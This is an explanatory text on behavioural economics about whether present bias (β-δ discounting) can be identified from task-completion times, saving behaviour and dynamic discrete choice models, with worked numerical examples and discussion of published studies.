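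Forgetting can also change how present-biased people behave. In the earlier example, a task costs 10 plus 1 for each day of delay, the deadline is day 22, and a sophisticated person has β = 0.75. With a perfect memory, they do the task on day 2. If they know that after day 1 they will forget the task until a reminder on day 22, waiting costs 0.75 × 31 = 23.25, compared with 10 for acting now, so they do it on day 1. Someone who wrongly trusts their memory waits, expecting to do the task on day 2, and finishes on day 22. The same β can therefore lead to completion on the first day, the second or the last, depending on the person's memory and what they believe about it.

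Keith Ericson showed in 2017 that a poor memory can help present-biased people by making delay riskier, so reminders they expect can leave them worse off. Reminders that are easy to set up protect time-consistent people from forgetting, but present-biased people may put off setting them up. Haas and Martarelli argue in *From delay to forgetting* (2026) that procrastination may also cause forgetting. Finding that someone forgot a task therefore does not rule out present bias as the original reason for the delay.

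Judging by the simulations, records of New York's parking fines provide better evidence of forgetting than completion times alone could. In *Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider studied 6.6 million tickets issued to 2 million people over two years. A policy change and a field experiment altered the letters the city sent to drivers. The letters had a strong effect, but their wording mattered little. Unless it makes paying easier, a letter with no new information should not affect someone who has the fine in mind, so forgetting seems to be a major cause of delay.

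In *Reminders Work, but for Whom?* (2022), Heffetz and colleagues report that the people least likely to deal with a parking ticket in the first place responded least to reminder letters, but did respond to incentives. Many came from disadvantaged groups, and they incurred large late penalties. Their weak response to the letters shows only that forgetting was not the main reason for their delay. The delay could still reflect present bias, a lack of money or difficulty dealing with the ticket.

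### Students who set their own deadlines

In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, 81 students had one word list to alphabetize for $20, and 197 had three for $15 each. Some students had only the final deadline, some could also set themselves earlier ones, and some of those with three lists were given evenly spaced deadlines. If students wanted deadlines to overcome present bias and chose them well, being able to set them should have helped them finish more lists. The table shows the percentage of lists completed.

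| | Final deadline only | Could set own deadlines | Deadlines set for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 45.6% | 57.1% | – |
| Three lists | 47.0% | 36.8% | 40.6% |

The difference for one list is small enough to be due to chance. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines did significantly worse than those who had only a final deadline.

Mistakes seem to explain much of this. If a student submitted a wrongly ordered list, the software reported an error but not where it was. Students who started close to a deadline had less time to try again, and many gave up. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 per cent never attempted the second. Before starting, students had estimated their chance of finishing everything at 83 to 91 per cent.

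Mistakes also affect estimates of β. In a 2018 version of the paper, Bisin and Hyndman fitted a model in which the cost of the task moves at random between a few levels. Their estimate of β for present-biased students with one list was 0.23 based on when students completed the list, but 0.62 based on when they attempted it. If an observer sees only completions, a student who tried early and failed looks like a procrastinator.

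Bisin and Hyndman also tested whether students were using deadlines as reminders by offering some students a daily email reminder in a further session. Nobody would pay $3 for it, and a quarter refused it even when it was free. Students were more likely to set deadlines when reminders were available (31 of 39) than when they were not (6 of 16), the opposite of what we would expect if deadlines were a substitute for reminders. This suggests that the students wanted commitment, but it isn't evidence that they needed it.

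### Why the present-biased students kept up with three lists

The students classed as present-biased lagged behind the others only when they had a single list. In the 2018 version, the estimate of β for three lists was 1. Perhaps the students' preferences were the same in both cases, but repetition let them play a different equilibrium. A student could treat the first list as a test case, as a smoker treats one cigarette, and work on it promptly for fear that failing at it would mean failing at all three. Many students stopped after giving up on the first list, which seems to fit this explanation.

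This explanation is doubtful because students who reason backward from the final deadline have only one best choice each day, apart from ties. A threat to abandon the remaining lists is not credible if the student would still gain by doing them. Such a rule could work only if students did not reason backward from the deadline.

A different equilibrium also does not explain why students set deadlines. A sophisticated student who expected to keep to a good rule would not need a deadline, but many students with three lists set one. The survey answers associated with giving up also differed from those associated with setting deadlines, so giving up does not seem to be the failure of a rule against procrastination.

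One simpler explanation is that students had to do the lists in order, so putting off the first left fewer chances to find an easy day for the others. This gave everyone more reason to start early and could have narrowed the gap between students with different values of β.

The classification may also be inaccurate, since it is based on how closely students resemble those who set deadlines. Those who set deadlines described themselves as less conscientious, but they also had more assignments and spent more time socialising, so the classification may partly measure how busy students were. Only 26 of the students with one list were classified as present-biased, so the comparison with students who had three lists is based on few people.

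Bisin and Hyndman's explanation is internal self-control, and they add that students underestimate how well it will work. If this explanation is right, β is not a fixed feature of a person, and an estimate from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Choosing whether to work today

An experiment at Simon Fraser University in Canada in 2020 and 2021 tried to measure sophistication without offering commitment. Participants earned $25 for transcribing strings of Greek letters on one day of a four-day week. They saw many possible schedules, such as 16 strings on Monday, 20 on Tuesday or 25 on Wednesday, and for each one chose whether to work "today" or "not today", knowing that one schedule, selected at random, would count. Some schedules offered three days and others only two of those days.

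Suppose a participant has β = 0.75 and δ = 1, and that each string takes one unit of effort. If they can work only on Monday or Tuesday, they wait until Tuesday, because 0.75 × 20 = 15, which is less than 16. If they can work only on Monday or Wednesday, they work on Monday, because 0.75 × 25 = 18.75, which is more than 16. If they can work only on Tuesday or Wednesday, they wait until Wednesday, because 18.75 is less than 20.

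With all three days available, their choice depends on their beliefs. A sophisticated person knows that they would not work on Tuesday, so they work on Monday. A naive person expects to work on Tuesday, waits, and ends up working on Wednesday. Adding Wednesday to the choice between Monday and Tuesday therefore makes the sophisticated person work earlier and the naive person work later. David Freeman proved in 2021 that such reversals reveal whether a person is sophisticated or naive, so researchers don't need to ask people about their beliefs.

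The experiment produced little inconsistency to classify. Of the 82 participants who finished it, 50 made time-consistent choices throughout, and 29 of those always chose to work on the first day available. Even when waiting would have reduced the work, participants chose to do it immediately about half the time. Fitting the β-δ model gave a β of 1.54, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.96, which would mean that people care more about effort tomorrow than effort today. A meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer found an average β of 0.88 in other experiments with real effort.

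Forgetting and the trouble of logging in are unlikely to explain the hurry, because participants received a reminder and had to log in every day. Some may simply have wanted to get the task over with. Earlier experiments with the same transcription task found present bias, but they asked people to divide work between dates rather than choose one day for all of it. If choosing a single day makes people want to get the task over with, that desire could also hide present bias in other records of completion times.

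The few reversals that did occur are also hard to interpret. About 9 per cent of the complete sets of choices contained reversals that suggest sophistication, and 1 per cent contained reversals that suggest naivety. But random choices would produce the first kind in 28 per cent of sets and the second in 11 per cent, because more combinations of choices count as the first kind. Some of the apparent sophistication may therefore be carelessness.

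## Saving: when a present-biased consumer looks time-consistent

Spending records contain many choices by the same person, since people decide how much to spend every month but finish a given task only once. The records also show the amounts of money involved, whereas the effort of a task such as filing a tax return is not recorded. Yet in one of the most common models of saving, a present-biased consumer spends exactly as an exponential discounter would, no matter how long the record is.

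### Spending down a fixed sum

A person has 1,000 to live on and no other income. The money earns no interest, and there is no last period. Spending c in a period gives utility log c, so a 1 per cent increase in spending adds the same utility whether the person is rich or poor. The person is sophisticated, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95.

Suppose every later self will spend the same fixed share of whatever money is left. If today's self leaves 1 per cent more, spending will be 1 per cent higher in every later period, which adds the same amount of utility each time. Today's self gives those later periods a total weight of βδ + βδ² + βδ³ + …, which equals βδ/(1 − δ), or 13.3. With W as the money available now, today's self therefore chooses c to maximise

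log c + [βδ/(1 − δ)] × log(W − c).

At the best choice, spending one more unit today gains as much as it loses later, so 1/c = [βδ/(1 − δ)]/(W − c). Rearranging gives

c/W = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ).

With these numbers, the share is 0.05/0.715, or about 7 per cent. It does not depend on W, so every self chooses the same share, and the plan is an equilibrium.

The person spends 69.93 in the first period, 65.04 in the second and 60.49 in the third, with each amount 93 per cent of the one before. Setting β = 1 in the formula shows that an exponential discounter with discount factor δ′ spends a share of 1 − δ′. The two people therefore spend the same if

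δ′ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ) = 0.93.

Many other combinations of β and δ produce the same spending, including those in this table.

| δ | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

In *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Barro (1999) derives a more general version of this result in continuous time. Under log utility, the share of wealth a person spends depends only on the sum of the discount weights, which is 14.3 in the example, so any discount function with the same sum leads to the same spending. This holds even if the person earns wages and the interest rate changes over time, provided that wealth includes the present value of future wages. With a long-run discount rate of 2 per cent a year and β between one-half and two-thirds, a person looks like an exponential discounter with a rate of 3 to 4 per cent. Barro took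 this as reassurance that economists could keep using the standard growth model, but it also makes β hard to estimate from spending.

The person's selves still disagree. In the first period, the person wants to spend 46.50 in the second, but spends 65.04 when it arrives. The observer sees only the 65.04. A naive person also spends 65.04, because the best share to spend today doesn't depend on what fixed share later selves will spend. The observer therefore also can't tell from spending whether people know about their own bias.

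### What would give the consumer away

A known last period would help the observer. With two periods left, the present-biased person's spending falls by 33.5 per cent from the first to the second, because the last self spends everything that remains and the self before it gives the last period a weight of only βδ = 0.665. The fall is 10 per cent with ten periods left and 7 per cent with fifty left. An exponential discounter's spending would fall at the same rate throughout. An observer who knew that utility was logarithmic could work out both β and δ from the last two falls. But a time-consistent person whose needs shrank towards the end could spend in the same way.

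Changing the utility function alone does not help distinguish a present-biased consumer from a time-consistent one. A common generalisation of log utility is *isoelastic* utility, c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ makes extra spending lose its value faster and θ = 1 gives log utility. *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Blow, Browning and Crawford, 2021) recounts Laibson's 1998 result that a sophisticated consumer with isoelastic utility and an infinite horizon still looks like an exponential discounter, because the consumer still spends a fixed share of wealth if the interest rate is constant.

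A change in the interest rate can matter if θ is not 1. The table shows how the same person would behave with θ = 2 at each of three permanent interest rates. The last column gives the δ that an exponential discounter with θ = 2 would need to produce the same spending.

| Interest rate per period | Spending next period, as a share of this period's | Apparent δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 0.942 |
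| 5% | 99.0% | 0.934 |
| 10% | 101.0% | 0.927 |

An exponential discounter's δ would not vary with the interest rate, so an observer who knew that θ was 2 could detect the present bias. An observer who also has to estimate θ has almost no evidence of it. An exponential discounter with θ = 2.40 and δ = 0.93 would behave exactly like the present-biased person at interest rates of 0 and 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the exponential discounter's spending next period would be 99.022 per cent of this period's, compared with 99.018 per cent for the present-biased person.

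Barro finds that when interest rates fall gradually, a present-biased household seems to become more patient if θ is above 1 and less patient if θ is below 1.

Assets that are hard to sell or withdraw are more useful evidence, because they let people commit. Suppose the person with 1,000 and log utility unexpectedly gains access to an account that can fix all later spending. They still spend 69.93 in the first period, but use the account to limit spending to 46.50 in the second, 44.18 in the third and so on. An exponential discounter would have no use for the account.

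Barro simulates this change for a whole economy, in which wages and interest rates also adjust. In the example with the strongest bias, people discount the immediate future at about 50 per cent a year. Consumption jumps by 76 per cent when commitment becomes possible, drops below its old path after about two years, and rises above it permanently after 41 years. In the model, better commitment therefore reduces saving at first and increases it later, but it would not affect time-consistent households.

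But the observer has to see the change happen. Once people have long been able to commit their spending for a fixed period ahead, they look like exponential discounters again, but more patient. Real reforms can also change several things at once. For example, a pension scheme that penalises early withdrawals may also subsidise saving, which can affect time-consistent people too.

### One consumer, many saving rules

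The derivation assumed that later selves spend a fixed share of their wealth. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith (2002) show that the same preferences can support a continuum of other saving rules. Under these rules, each self's choice depends only on current wealth, so past lapses are not punished.

Suppose the person still has β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and log utility, but savings earn 10 per cent a period. If the person spends a fixed share, wealth and spending both grow by 2.3 per cent a period. Krusell and Smith's rules instead lead to a target wealth of, say, 1,000. Below the target is a series of wealth levels, or steps, that get closer together as they rise. A self on one step, or between it and the next, saves exactly enough to put the following self on the next step. The steps are spaced so that a self on one is indifferent between staying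 there and moving up.

No self near the target wants to depart from this rule:

- **Saving slightly more** does not move the next self up a step, so that self spends all the extra. One more unit saved becomes 1.1 units next period, which today's self values at 0.665 × 1.1 = 0.73.
- **Saving slightly less** leaves the next self just short of a step, so that self spends more and saves a whole step less. The next self is indifferent to this, but today's self, who gives more weight to the periods after next, is worse off.

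The second point depends on present bias. The next self weighs the period after its own at βδ = 0.665 relative to its own period, while today's self weighs that later period at δ = 0.95 relative to the next self's period. If β were 1, the two selves would agree and the penalty for saving slightly less would disappear.

The construction works if the interest rate lies between (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ) − 1, which in this example means between 7.5 and 50 per cent a period, so it does not apply to the 1,000 that earned no interest. At any fixed rate in that range, any level of wealth can be the target, although Krusell and Smith prove that each rule is an equilibrium only for wealth in some range around its target. Someone with 990 might keep it at 990 for ever, while someone with identical preferences gradually builds it up to 1,000. Krusell and Smith note in an earlier abstract that they cannot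 rule out that two identical people in the same situation will make different decisions.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting and log utility would infer a δ′ of 0.93 for the person whose wealth grows by 2.3 per cent a period and 0.91 for the person whose wealth stays at 990. The estimates differ only because the two people are in different equilibria.

Adding a last period can rule out all but one spending rule, as it did for tasks. With log utility, reasoning back from the end gives a single spending share for each period, and the share in early periods approaches 7 per cent as the end moves further away. An economist can therefore justify the fixed-share rule as the limit of the finite-life rule as life gets longer.

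Computing the saving rule has proved difficult. Maliar and Maliar (2015), in *Ruling Out Multiplicity of Smooth Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, study a model with log utility whose exact solution is known. A standard numerical method found that solution when they approximated the saving rule at 30 levels of wealth, but failed to converge with 210 or more. They attribute the failure to the equation that the method solves. Each self's best choice depends on how strongly the next self's saving responds to wealth, so the equation is a differential equation with a family of smooth solutions.

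In their example, the solutions differ by a multiple of a term that becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero. Requiring a person with no wealth to consume nothing removes that term and leaves one solution. With this condition, the method converged for every β they tried between 0.05 and 3. It also worked when they required the rule to have a suitable shape, such as being smooth and increasing. They caution that the special case with an exact solution is the only one in which they know the finite-life solution approaches the infinite-life one. An economist can use these conditions to choose which rule to compute, but an observer would still have to assume that people follow it.

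### A test that leaves the utility function open

To avoid choosing a utility function, Blow and colleagues asked whether any concave one could explain a household's purchases, given the prices and interest rates it faced.

Their test has two parts. Within each period, the household's choices among goods must be consistent with stable tastes. For example, a household that buys one basket when it could have afforded another should not later buy the second when the first is cheaper. Across periods, the test looks at how the household trades off spending now against spending next period. An exponential discounter always uses the same discount factor, δ. A sophisticated present-biased consumer acts as if the discount factor were

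δ × [1 − (1 − β)μ],

where μ is the share of any extra wealth that the next self would spend at once. The more the next self would spend, the less today's self wants to leave. In the log example, μ is 0.07 and the formula gives 0.93. In the last period, μ is 1 and it gives 0.665.

The apparent discount factor can change over time because μ can, so Blow and colleagues accept any series of discount factors below 1. They prove that naive consumers can produce the same data as sophisticated ones. An exponential discounter with δ below 1 also passes, so the test can find behaviour that exponential discounting does not explain, but it cannot detect a present-biased consumer whose choices look exponential.

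Blow and colleagues also have to assume that the household knows its future income and prices, and that it borrows and saves at a single interest rate that the observer knows. Otherwise, an unexpected loss of income or an unseen change in the interest rate could explain any pattern of spending. They therefore chose a sample of 3,134 Spanish couples in which the husband had a full-time job outside farming and the wife was not in the labour force. The couples were surveyed for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997.

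The table compares the households' pass rates with the share of random affordable choices that would pass. That share follows from the measure of predictive success that Blow and colleagues report.

| Model | Households | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes within each period only | 93.7% | 92.8% |
| β-δ, any concave utility function | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| β-δ, with restrictions that isoelastic utility satisfies | 19.5% | 15.8% |
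| Exponential | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Blow and colleagues conclude that β-δ discounting explains behaviour significantly better than exponential discounting, even allowing for its greater flexibility, but its advantage over chance is a modest 7 percentage points or so. Some time-consistent households may have failed the exponential test because their needs or incomes changed in ways the survey missed, and then passed the looser β-δ test. Blow and colleagues suggest that two exponential discounters with different values of δ may also look time-inconsistent as a couple.

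Heavy smokers and households that spent little on health were each about 5 percentage points more likely to pass the β-δ test. This is consistent with present bias, but also with ordinary impatience.

Among households that passed, the estimates averaged 0.96 for the quarterly δ and 0.84 for β. However, the test gives only an upper limit on each household's β, so 0.84 is an average of upper limits. Any lower β would fit equally well with suitable values of μ.

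### Why first-order conditions are not enough

The test relies on *first-order conditions*, under which a small change in spending in any period should bring no gain. In *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025) show that these conditions are too permissive for present-biased consumers. The main problem is that Blow and colleagues let μ, which describes how much the next self would spend, take any value between 0 and 1, although the utility function determines it.

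In a small example of what can go wrong, a person consumes 1 unit of a single good in each of three periods, at prices of 2.5, 2 and 1, which fall because savings earn interest. For the second self to choose equal amounts in periods 2 and 3, βδ must be 1/2. For the first self to choose equal amounts in periods 1 and 2, the apparent discount factor between them must be 2/2.5 = 0.8. An exponential discounter cannot satisfy both conditions, but the values δ = 1, β = 0.5 and μ = 0.4 do, so the data pass the β-δ test.

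But μ must be 2/3, not 0.4. A second self with a little more money would still want equal consumption in periods 2 and 3, and buying one more unit in each costs 2 + 1 = 3, of which 2 goes on period 2. With βδ = 1/2, the apparent discount factor is then (δ + 1)/3, which equals 0.8 only if δ is 1.4. The model requires δ to be at most 1, so no sophisticated β-δ consumer would make these choices. The problem also arises at lower interest rates. With prices of 1.12, 1.1 and 1, the data again pass the test, but an equilibrium would require a δ of about 1.06.

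If consumption differed slightly between periods, some utility function could produce the right μ, but it would have to be strange. For example, if the person consumed a little more in period 2 than in periods 1 and 3 at the original prices, their *absolute risk aversion*, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines, would have to be at least three times as high in period 2 as in period 3. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite strong evidence that risk aversion does not rise with consumption. They also prove that if such jumps are ruled out, whole ranges of data pass the test but cannot come from an equilibrium.

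Linking μ to the utility function would improve the test but not fix it, because first-order conditions can hold at a minimum as well as a maximum. For an exponential discounter with concave utility, the conditions are sufficient for a maximum. For a present-biased consumer, the way the second self divides the remaining money can create a minimum that also satisfies them. In an example with β = δ = 0.8, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find consumption levels that satisfy every first-order condition, with the correct μ, even though the first self would gain from a small change in either direction.

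The test can also give the wrong β and δ for a consumer who is present-biased. Suppose someone consumes equal amounts in three periods at prices of 1.931, 1.504 and 1. The only values consistent with an equilibrium are β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. The first-order conditions also allow β = 0.665 and δ = 1, which would make the person seem more present-biased and more patient in the long run.

So β-δ discounting can explain the behaviour of at most 44.5 per cent of the Spanish households. Echenique and Tserenjigmid do not calculate how far this share would fall under a stricter test. Such a test would also exclude some of the random choices, so the model's advantage over chance could shrink or grow. The 2 per cent figure for exponential discounting would not change, because first-order conditions are sufficient for that model.

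Blow commented on an earlier draft of the critique, but Blow and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that the problem is very difficult and that the original test made progress. An earlier version of their paper, *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023), proposed separate tests for naive and sophisticated people and described these tests as better suited to laboratory experiments.

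## Models of repeated choice: which assumptions identify present bias

Saving is a choice of how much to spend, but many repeated decisions are choices between a few options, such as whether to work this year or have a medical test. Econometricians study these decisions with *dynamic discrete choice models*, which can identify β and δ only with assumptions about what affects utility and when.

### A choice, a state and a shock

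In each period of such a model, a person chooses one of a few actions. The utility of each action has two parts. One depends on the *state*, the circumstances that the observer can also see, such as prices or the person's income. The other is a *shock*, a random amount that only the person sees and that is new each period. The person's action can affect the next state. The observer can estimate the probabilities of the different states from the records, and the model assumes that the person knows them.

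Researchers usually assume that the shocks follow a type-1 extreme value distribution. The log odds of choosing one action over another (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) then equal the difference between their values to the current self, excluding the shocks. For example, a person choosing between two actions picks each half the time if they are worth the same, and picks the better one 80 per cent of the time if it is worth 1.39 more.

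Suppose a person can take an evening class or stay at home in each of three terms. In the first two terms, there is an even chance of a notice on the door offering a discount next term to anyone who enrols now. The utility of the class is 0 at full price and 1.39 with a discount, and the utility of staying at home is always 0. The person is sophisticated, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. An observer with unlimited data would see these enrolment rates:

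| | First term | Second term | Last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, no notice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Full price, notice | 65.6% | 64.0% | – |
| Discount, no notice | – | 80% | 80% |
| Discount, notice | – | 87.7% | – |

### Why any discount factor fits

The observer can start with the last term, when there is no future to consider, so the log odds of enrolling equal the utility of the class. This utility is 0 at full price and 1.39 with a discount. With extreme value shocks, the choice between the class and staying at home is worth −ln(share who stay at home). This is 1.61 with a discount and 0.69 without, so a discount in the last term is worth 0.92.

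In the second term, the log odds of enrolling at full price when there is a notice are 0.58, which is the sum of the utility of the class that day and βδ × 0.92. If βδ is 0.63, the utility of the class is 0, which is correct. If βδ is 0.9, a utility of −0.25 fits equally well. Even a βδ of 0, which describes a person who ignores the future completely, would fit if the notice itself somehow made the class more enjoyable by 0.58.

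John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that this problem is general for exponential discounters. If utility can vary freely with the state, every discount factor fits the data. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the result to sophisticated present-biased people. For any β and δ, working back from the last period, as in the example, gives exactly one set of utilities that reproduces the choices.

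Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, and estimating only the utilities, but this approach cannot be used to estimate the discount factor itself.

### States that change prospects but not present utility

In the example, it is reasonable to assume that a notice about next term's price does not make this term's class more enjoyable. This is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some state affects a person's prospects but not their present utility. The observer can then compare second-term enrolment with and without the notice. The present utility of the class is the same in both cases, so the whole difference in log odds comes from the future:

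0.58 − 0 = βδ × 0.92.

This gives βδ = 0.63. The inference works only because the notice changes the value of enrolling. If the discount were worth nothing in the last term, the notice would have no effect, and we could learn nothing from it about time discounting.

Judith Chevalier and Austan Goolsbee applied the same idea to real purchases by assuming that a textbook's expected resale price does not affect what a student gets from it now. Other applications also assume a particular formula for utility, as *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes, so their results may depend partly on that formula and not only on the exclusion restriction.

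One exclusion restriction gives one equation for an exponential discounter's δ, but Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this equation can have several solutions. If a state affects prospects several periods ahead, the equation contains higher powers of δ. For example, suppose a state improves prospects one period ahead but worsens them two periods ahead, and the equation is δ − δ² = 0.24. Both δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.6 solve it. Abbring and Daljord prove that the number of solutions is finite if we exclude values of δ close to 1, and that there is only one if the decision is when to stop or when to replace something, such as an engine.

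Magnac and Thesmar had proved that a different kind of exclusion restriction could identify a single value of the discount factor. Their restriction held fixed the difference in value between two sequences of choices. The person either takes some action now and a reference action next period, or takes the reference action in both periods, and chooses freely afterwards in either case. That difference depends on future as well as present utility, so it is hard to say when a real change would leave it unaffected. Abbring and Daljord complain that applied researchers often cite this result as if it were about present utility.

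### Fang and Wang's claim

Present bias adds at least one more unknown. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied how much present bias and naivety affected women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Their model has no last period and allows people to be partially naive, so they had to estimate β, δ and β̂, the present bias that people expect to have in future. They claimed that with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every dataset the model could generate would identify all three, along with the utilities.

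Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that this claim is empty. Fang and Wang's proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. The theorem they use then implies that, if certain technical conditions hold, almost any list of probabilities contradicts the model. But the theorem has no implications for the rare exceptions, which include the datasets that the model can generate. Fang and Wang also did not check that the technical conditions hold.

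A simple example from the comment shows why having more equations than unknowns is not enough to identify the unknowns. Suppose a model has two unknowns, *a* and *b*, and predicts that three measurements will each equal *a* + *b*. Almost any three numbers would contradict this model, because they would differ from one another. But if the measurements agree, they reveal only the sum, and more measurements of the same kind would not reveal *a* or *b* separately.

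The comment leaves open whether the mammography model identifies present bias. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that the model may well be identified if people are sophisticated, but their method does not extend to people who are partially naive.

### Separating β from δ

In the second term of the evening class, β and δ appear only as the product βδ. More exclusion restrictions in that term would still identify only βδ. To separate β from δ, the observer needs a choice that affects at least two later periods.

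The first-term choice does this. If there is a notice and the person enrols, they get a discount in the second term, which raises their expected utility in that term by 0.926. It also makes them likelier to enrol in the second term and so to get another discount in the last term, which is worth 0.108 on average. The observer can calculate both figures from the enrolment rates once βδ is known. The first self weighs them by βδ and βδ², and the notice raises the log odds of enrolling by 0.645, so

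0.645 = βδ × (0.926 + 0.108δ).

With βδ = 0.63, this gives a δ of about 0.9 and a β of about 0.7.

Abbring and colleagues use the same steps in their three-period example, where two exclusion restrictions also give a single solution. Two restrictions generally give a finite set of pairs of β and δ. If one restriction applies to a choice with *m* periods still to follow and the other to a choice with *n*, the set contains at most *m* × *n* pairs. If there is no last period, the limit is the square of the number of states. But infinitely many pairs fit if the two equations share a common factor, as they do when both restrictions concern the second-to-last period.

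This result assumes unlimited data, and the evidence that separates β from δ can be very weak. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.63 would have almost the same enrolment rates as the present-biased person in the table. The only difference is that the exponential discounter would respond to a first-term notice 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for the present-biased person.

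Abbring and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with three periods, six states and a million people, where the true values were β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities, but their estimates from 100 random samples were scattered along the curve βδ = 0.4. They could therefore estimate the product fairly precisely, but could not distinguish strong present bias with long-run patience from weak present bias with long-run impatience.

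They also applied the method to American households' purchases of margarine. Buying a brand can create a habit, so a household that looks ahead will consider the brand's likely future price. They assumed that rival brands' prices help predict future prices but do not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today. This assumption provided 3,400 usable pairs of states, far more than the minimum of two, but β and δ were still hard to separate. The version released in 2025 leaves out the estimates because Daljord had died in 2020 and the other authors no longer had access to the data.

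### Actions that end the decision

Some actions, such as completing a one-off task, buying solar panels or dropping out of school, leave nothing further to decide. In *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023), such a *terminating action* helps to identify β and δ. The other main assumption is that the utility of an action in a given state does not change over time. If the log odds of choices in the same state change with the amount of time left, the change must therefore come from a change in the value of waiting.

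Suppose a sophisticated person has three days to do an optional task, and the completion rates are 34.06, 39.25 and 50 per cent. Waiting gives a utility of 0 and doing the task gives the same average utility every day, apart from extreme value shocks. An observer who knows this can work backwards:

1. On day 3, the person does the task half the time, so its average utility is 0. Having the choice that day is worth −ln 0.5 = 0.693.
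2. On day 2, the log odds of waiting are 0.437. This must equal βδ × 0.693, so βδ is 0.63.
3. On day 1, the log odds of waiting are 0.661, so the prospects from day 2 onwards must be worth 0.661/0.63 = 1.049, seen from day 2 but without present bias.
4. If β were 1, those prospects would be worth only 0.935. The extra 0.114 arises because the day-1 self cares more about day 3, relative to day 2, than the day-2 self does.

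The day-2 self weights day 3 by βδ, while the day-1 self weights it by δ relative to day 2. The person waits on day 2 with probability 0.6075 and then has a choice worth 0.693, so the 0.114 must equal (δ − βδ) × 0.6075 × 0.693. δ − βδ is therefore 0.27, so δ is 0.9 and β is 0.7.

By Heidhues and Strack's theorem, these three completion rates are consistent with every β and δ if the observer doesn't know how the shocks are distributed. The observer here knows the distribution and can therefore identify both parameters.

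Wang and colleagues infer the level of utility from differences between states, so they do not need to assume that waiting has a utility of 0. Their method requires that waiting lead to sufficiently different prospects in different states. If the observer sees the last three periods and people are sophisticated, each state gives an equation linear in βδ and δ, and the observer can solve for both with an ordinary regression. If the last periods are missing, any four consecutive periods can be used instead, but the equations are no longer linear and may have several separate solutions.

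Naive people are harder to study because their choices depend on what they wrongly expect to do later. A naive person with the same β and δ expects to do the task on day 2 with a probability of 34.9 per cent, but the actual probability is 39.25 per cent. The observer never sees this expectation. But everyone behaves alike on the last day, whatever their present bias, so the observer can work out what a naive person expects to do the day before. Wang and colleagues use this to find β and δ from the last three periods, though there may again be several separate solutions. They have no such result for naive people when the last periods are missing.

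They also assume that the observer knows whether each person is naive or sophisticated. In the example, the naive person's completion rate on day 1 is 34.00 per cent and the sophisticated person's is 34.06 per cent, so the data would hardly show which type a person is. Mistaking the naive person for a sophisticated one would matter little here, because the observer would estimate β at 0.69.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtains single values of β and δ for sophisticated people without requiring a terminating action. Instead, the observer must know of pairs of actions that give the same utility and must assume that utility does not change over time.

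Wang and colleagues tested their methods on simulated decisions about solar panels, with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.8. The regression needed samples of at least 50,000 people. When they assumed that utility was linear in the panels' quality, 5,000 people were enough. But when they also set the utility of buying panels to zero, as researchers often do for one of the actions, the estimates of β and δ were far from the true values. The resulting model also greatly overestimated how many people would respond to a subsidy in the first few periods.

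### If the shocks or the horizon are wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows the distribution of the shocks. Without that knowledge, every discount factor can again fit the choices, as Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed for exponential discounters. A wrong assumption about the distribution can also give a precise but false answer. In the three-day task, the choice each day depends on the difference between the shock to doing the task and the shock to waiting. The table shows what the same three completion rates imply under different assumptions about that difference.

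| Distribution of the difference | β | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (correct) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Uniform | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Laplace | 0.48 | 1.01 |

The fit is perfect in every row because there are three completion rates and three unknowns. An observer who assumed that δ is below 1 could reject the Laplace distribution, but the data would not help them choose among the others. More states or more days would add equations, which might rule out some distributions.

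The observer also needs to know when the last period is. Suppose the person has four days, and the completion rates are 31.08, 34.06, 39.25 and 50 per cent. An observer who sees only the first three days, and thinks the third is the last, would conclude that the task is mildly unpleasant, because the person does it less than half the time on their apparent last chance. Working backwards from the third day, the observer would estimate β at 0.48 and δ at 0.93. Wang and colleagues' four-period method avoids this mistake for sophisticated people, because it does not require the observer to know what happens after the records end.

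### One equilibrium or several

When the model has a last period, reasoning back from the end gives a single equilibrium, as it did for tasks with deadlines. Because the shocks are continuously distributed, ties have probability zero and the model needs no rule for breaking them. Preferences therefore determine a single probability for every choice.

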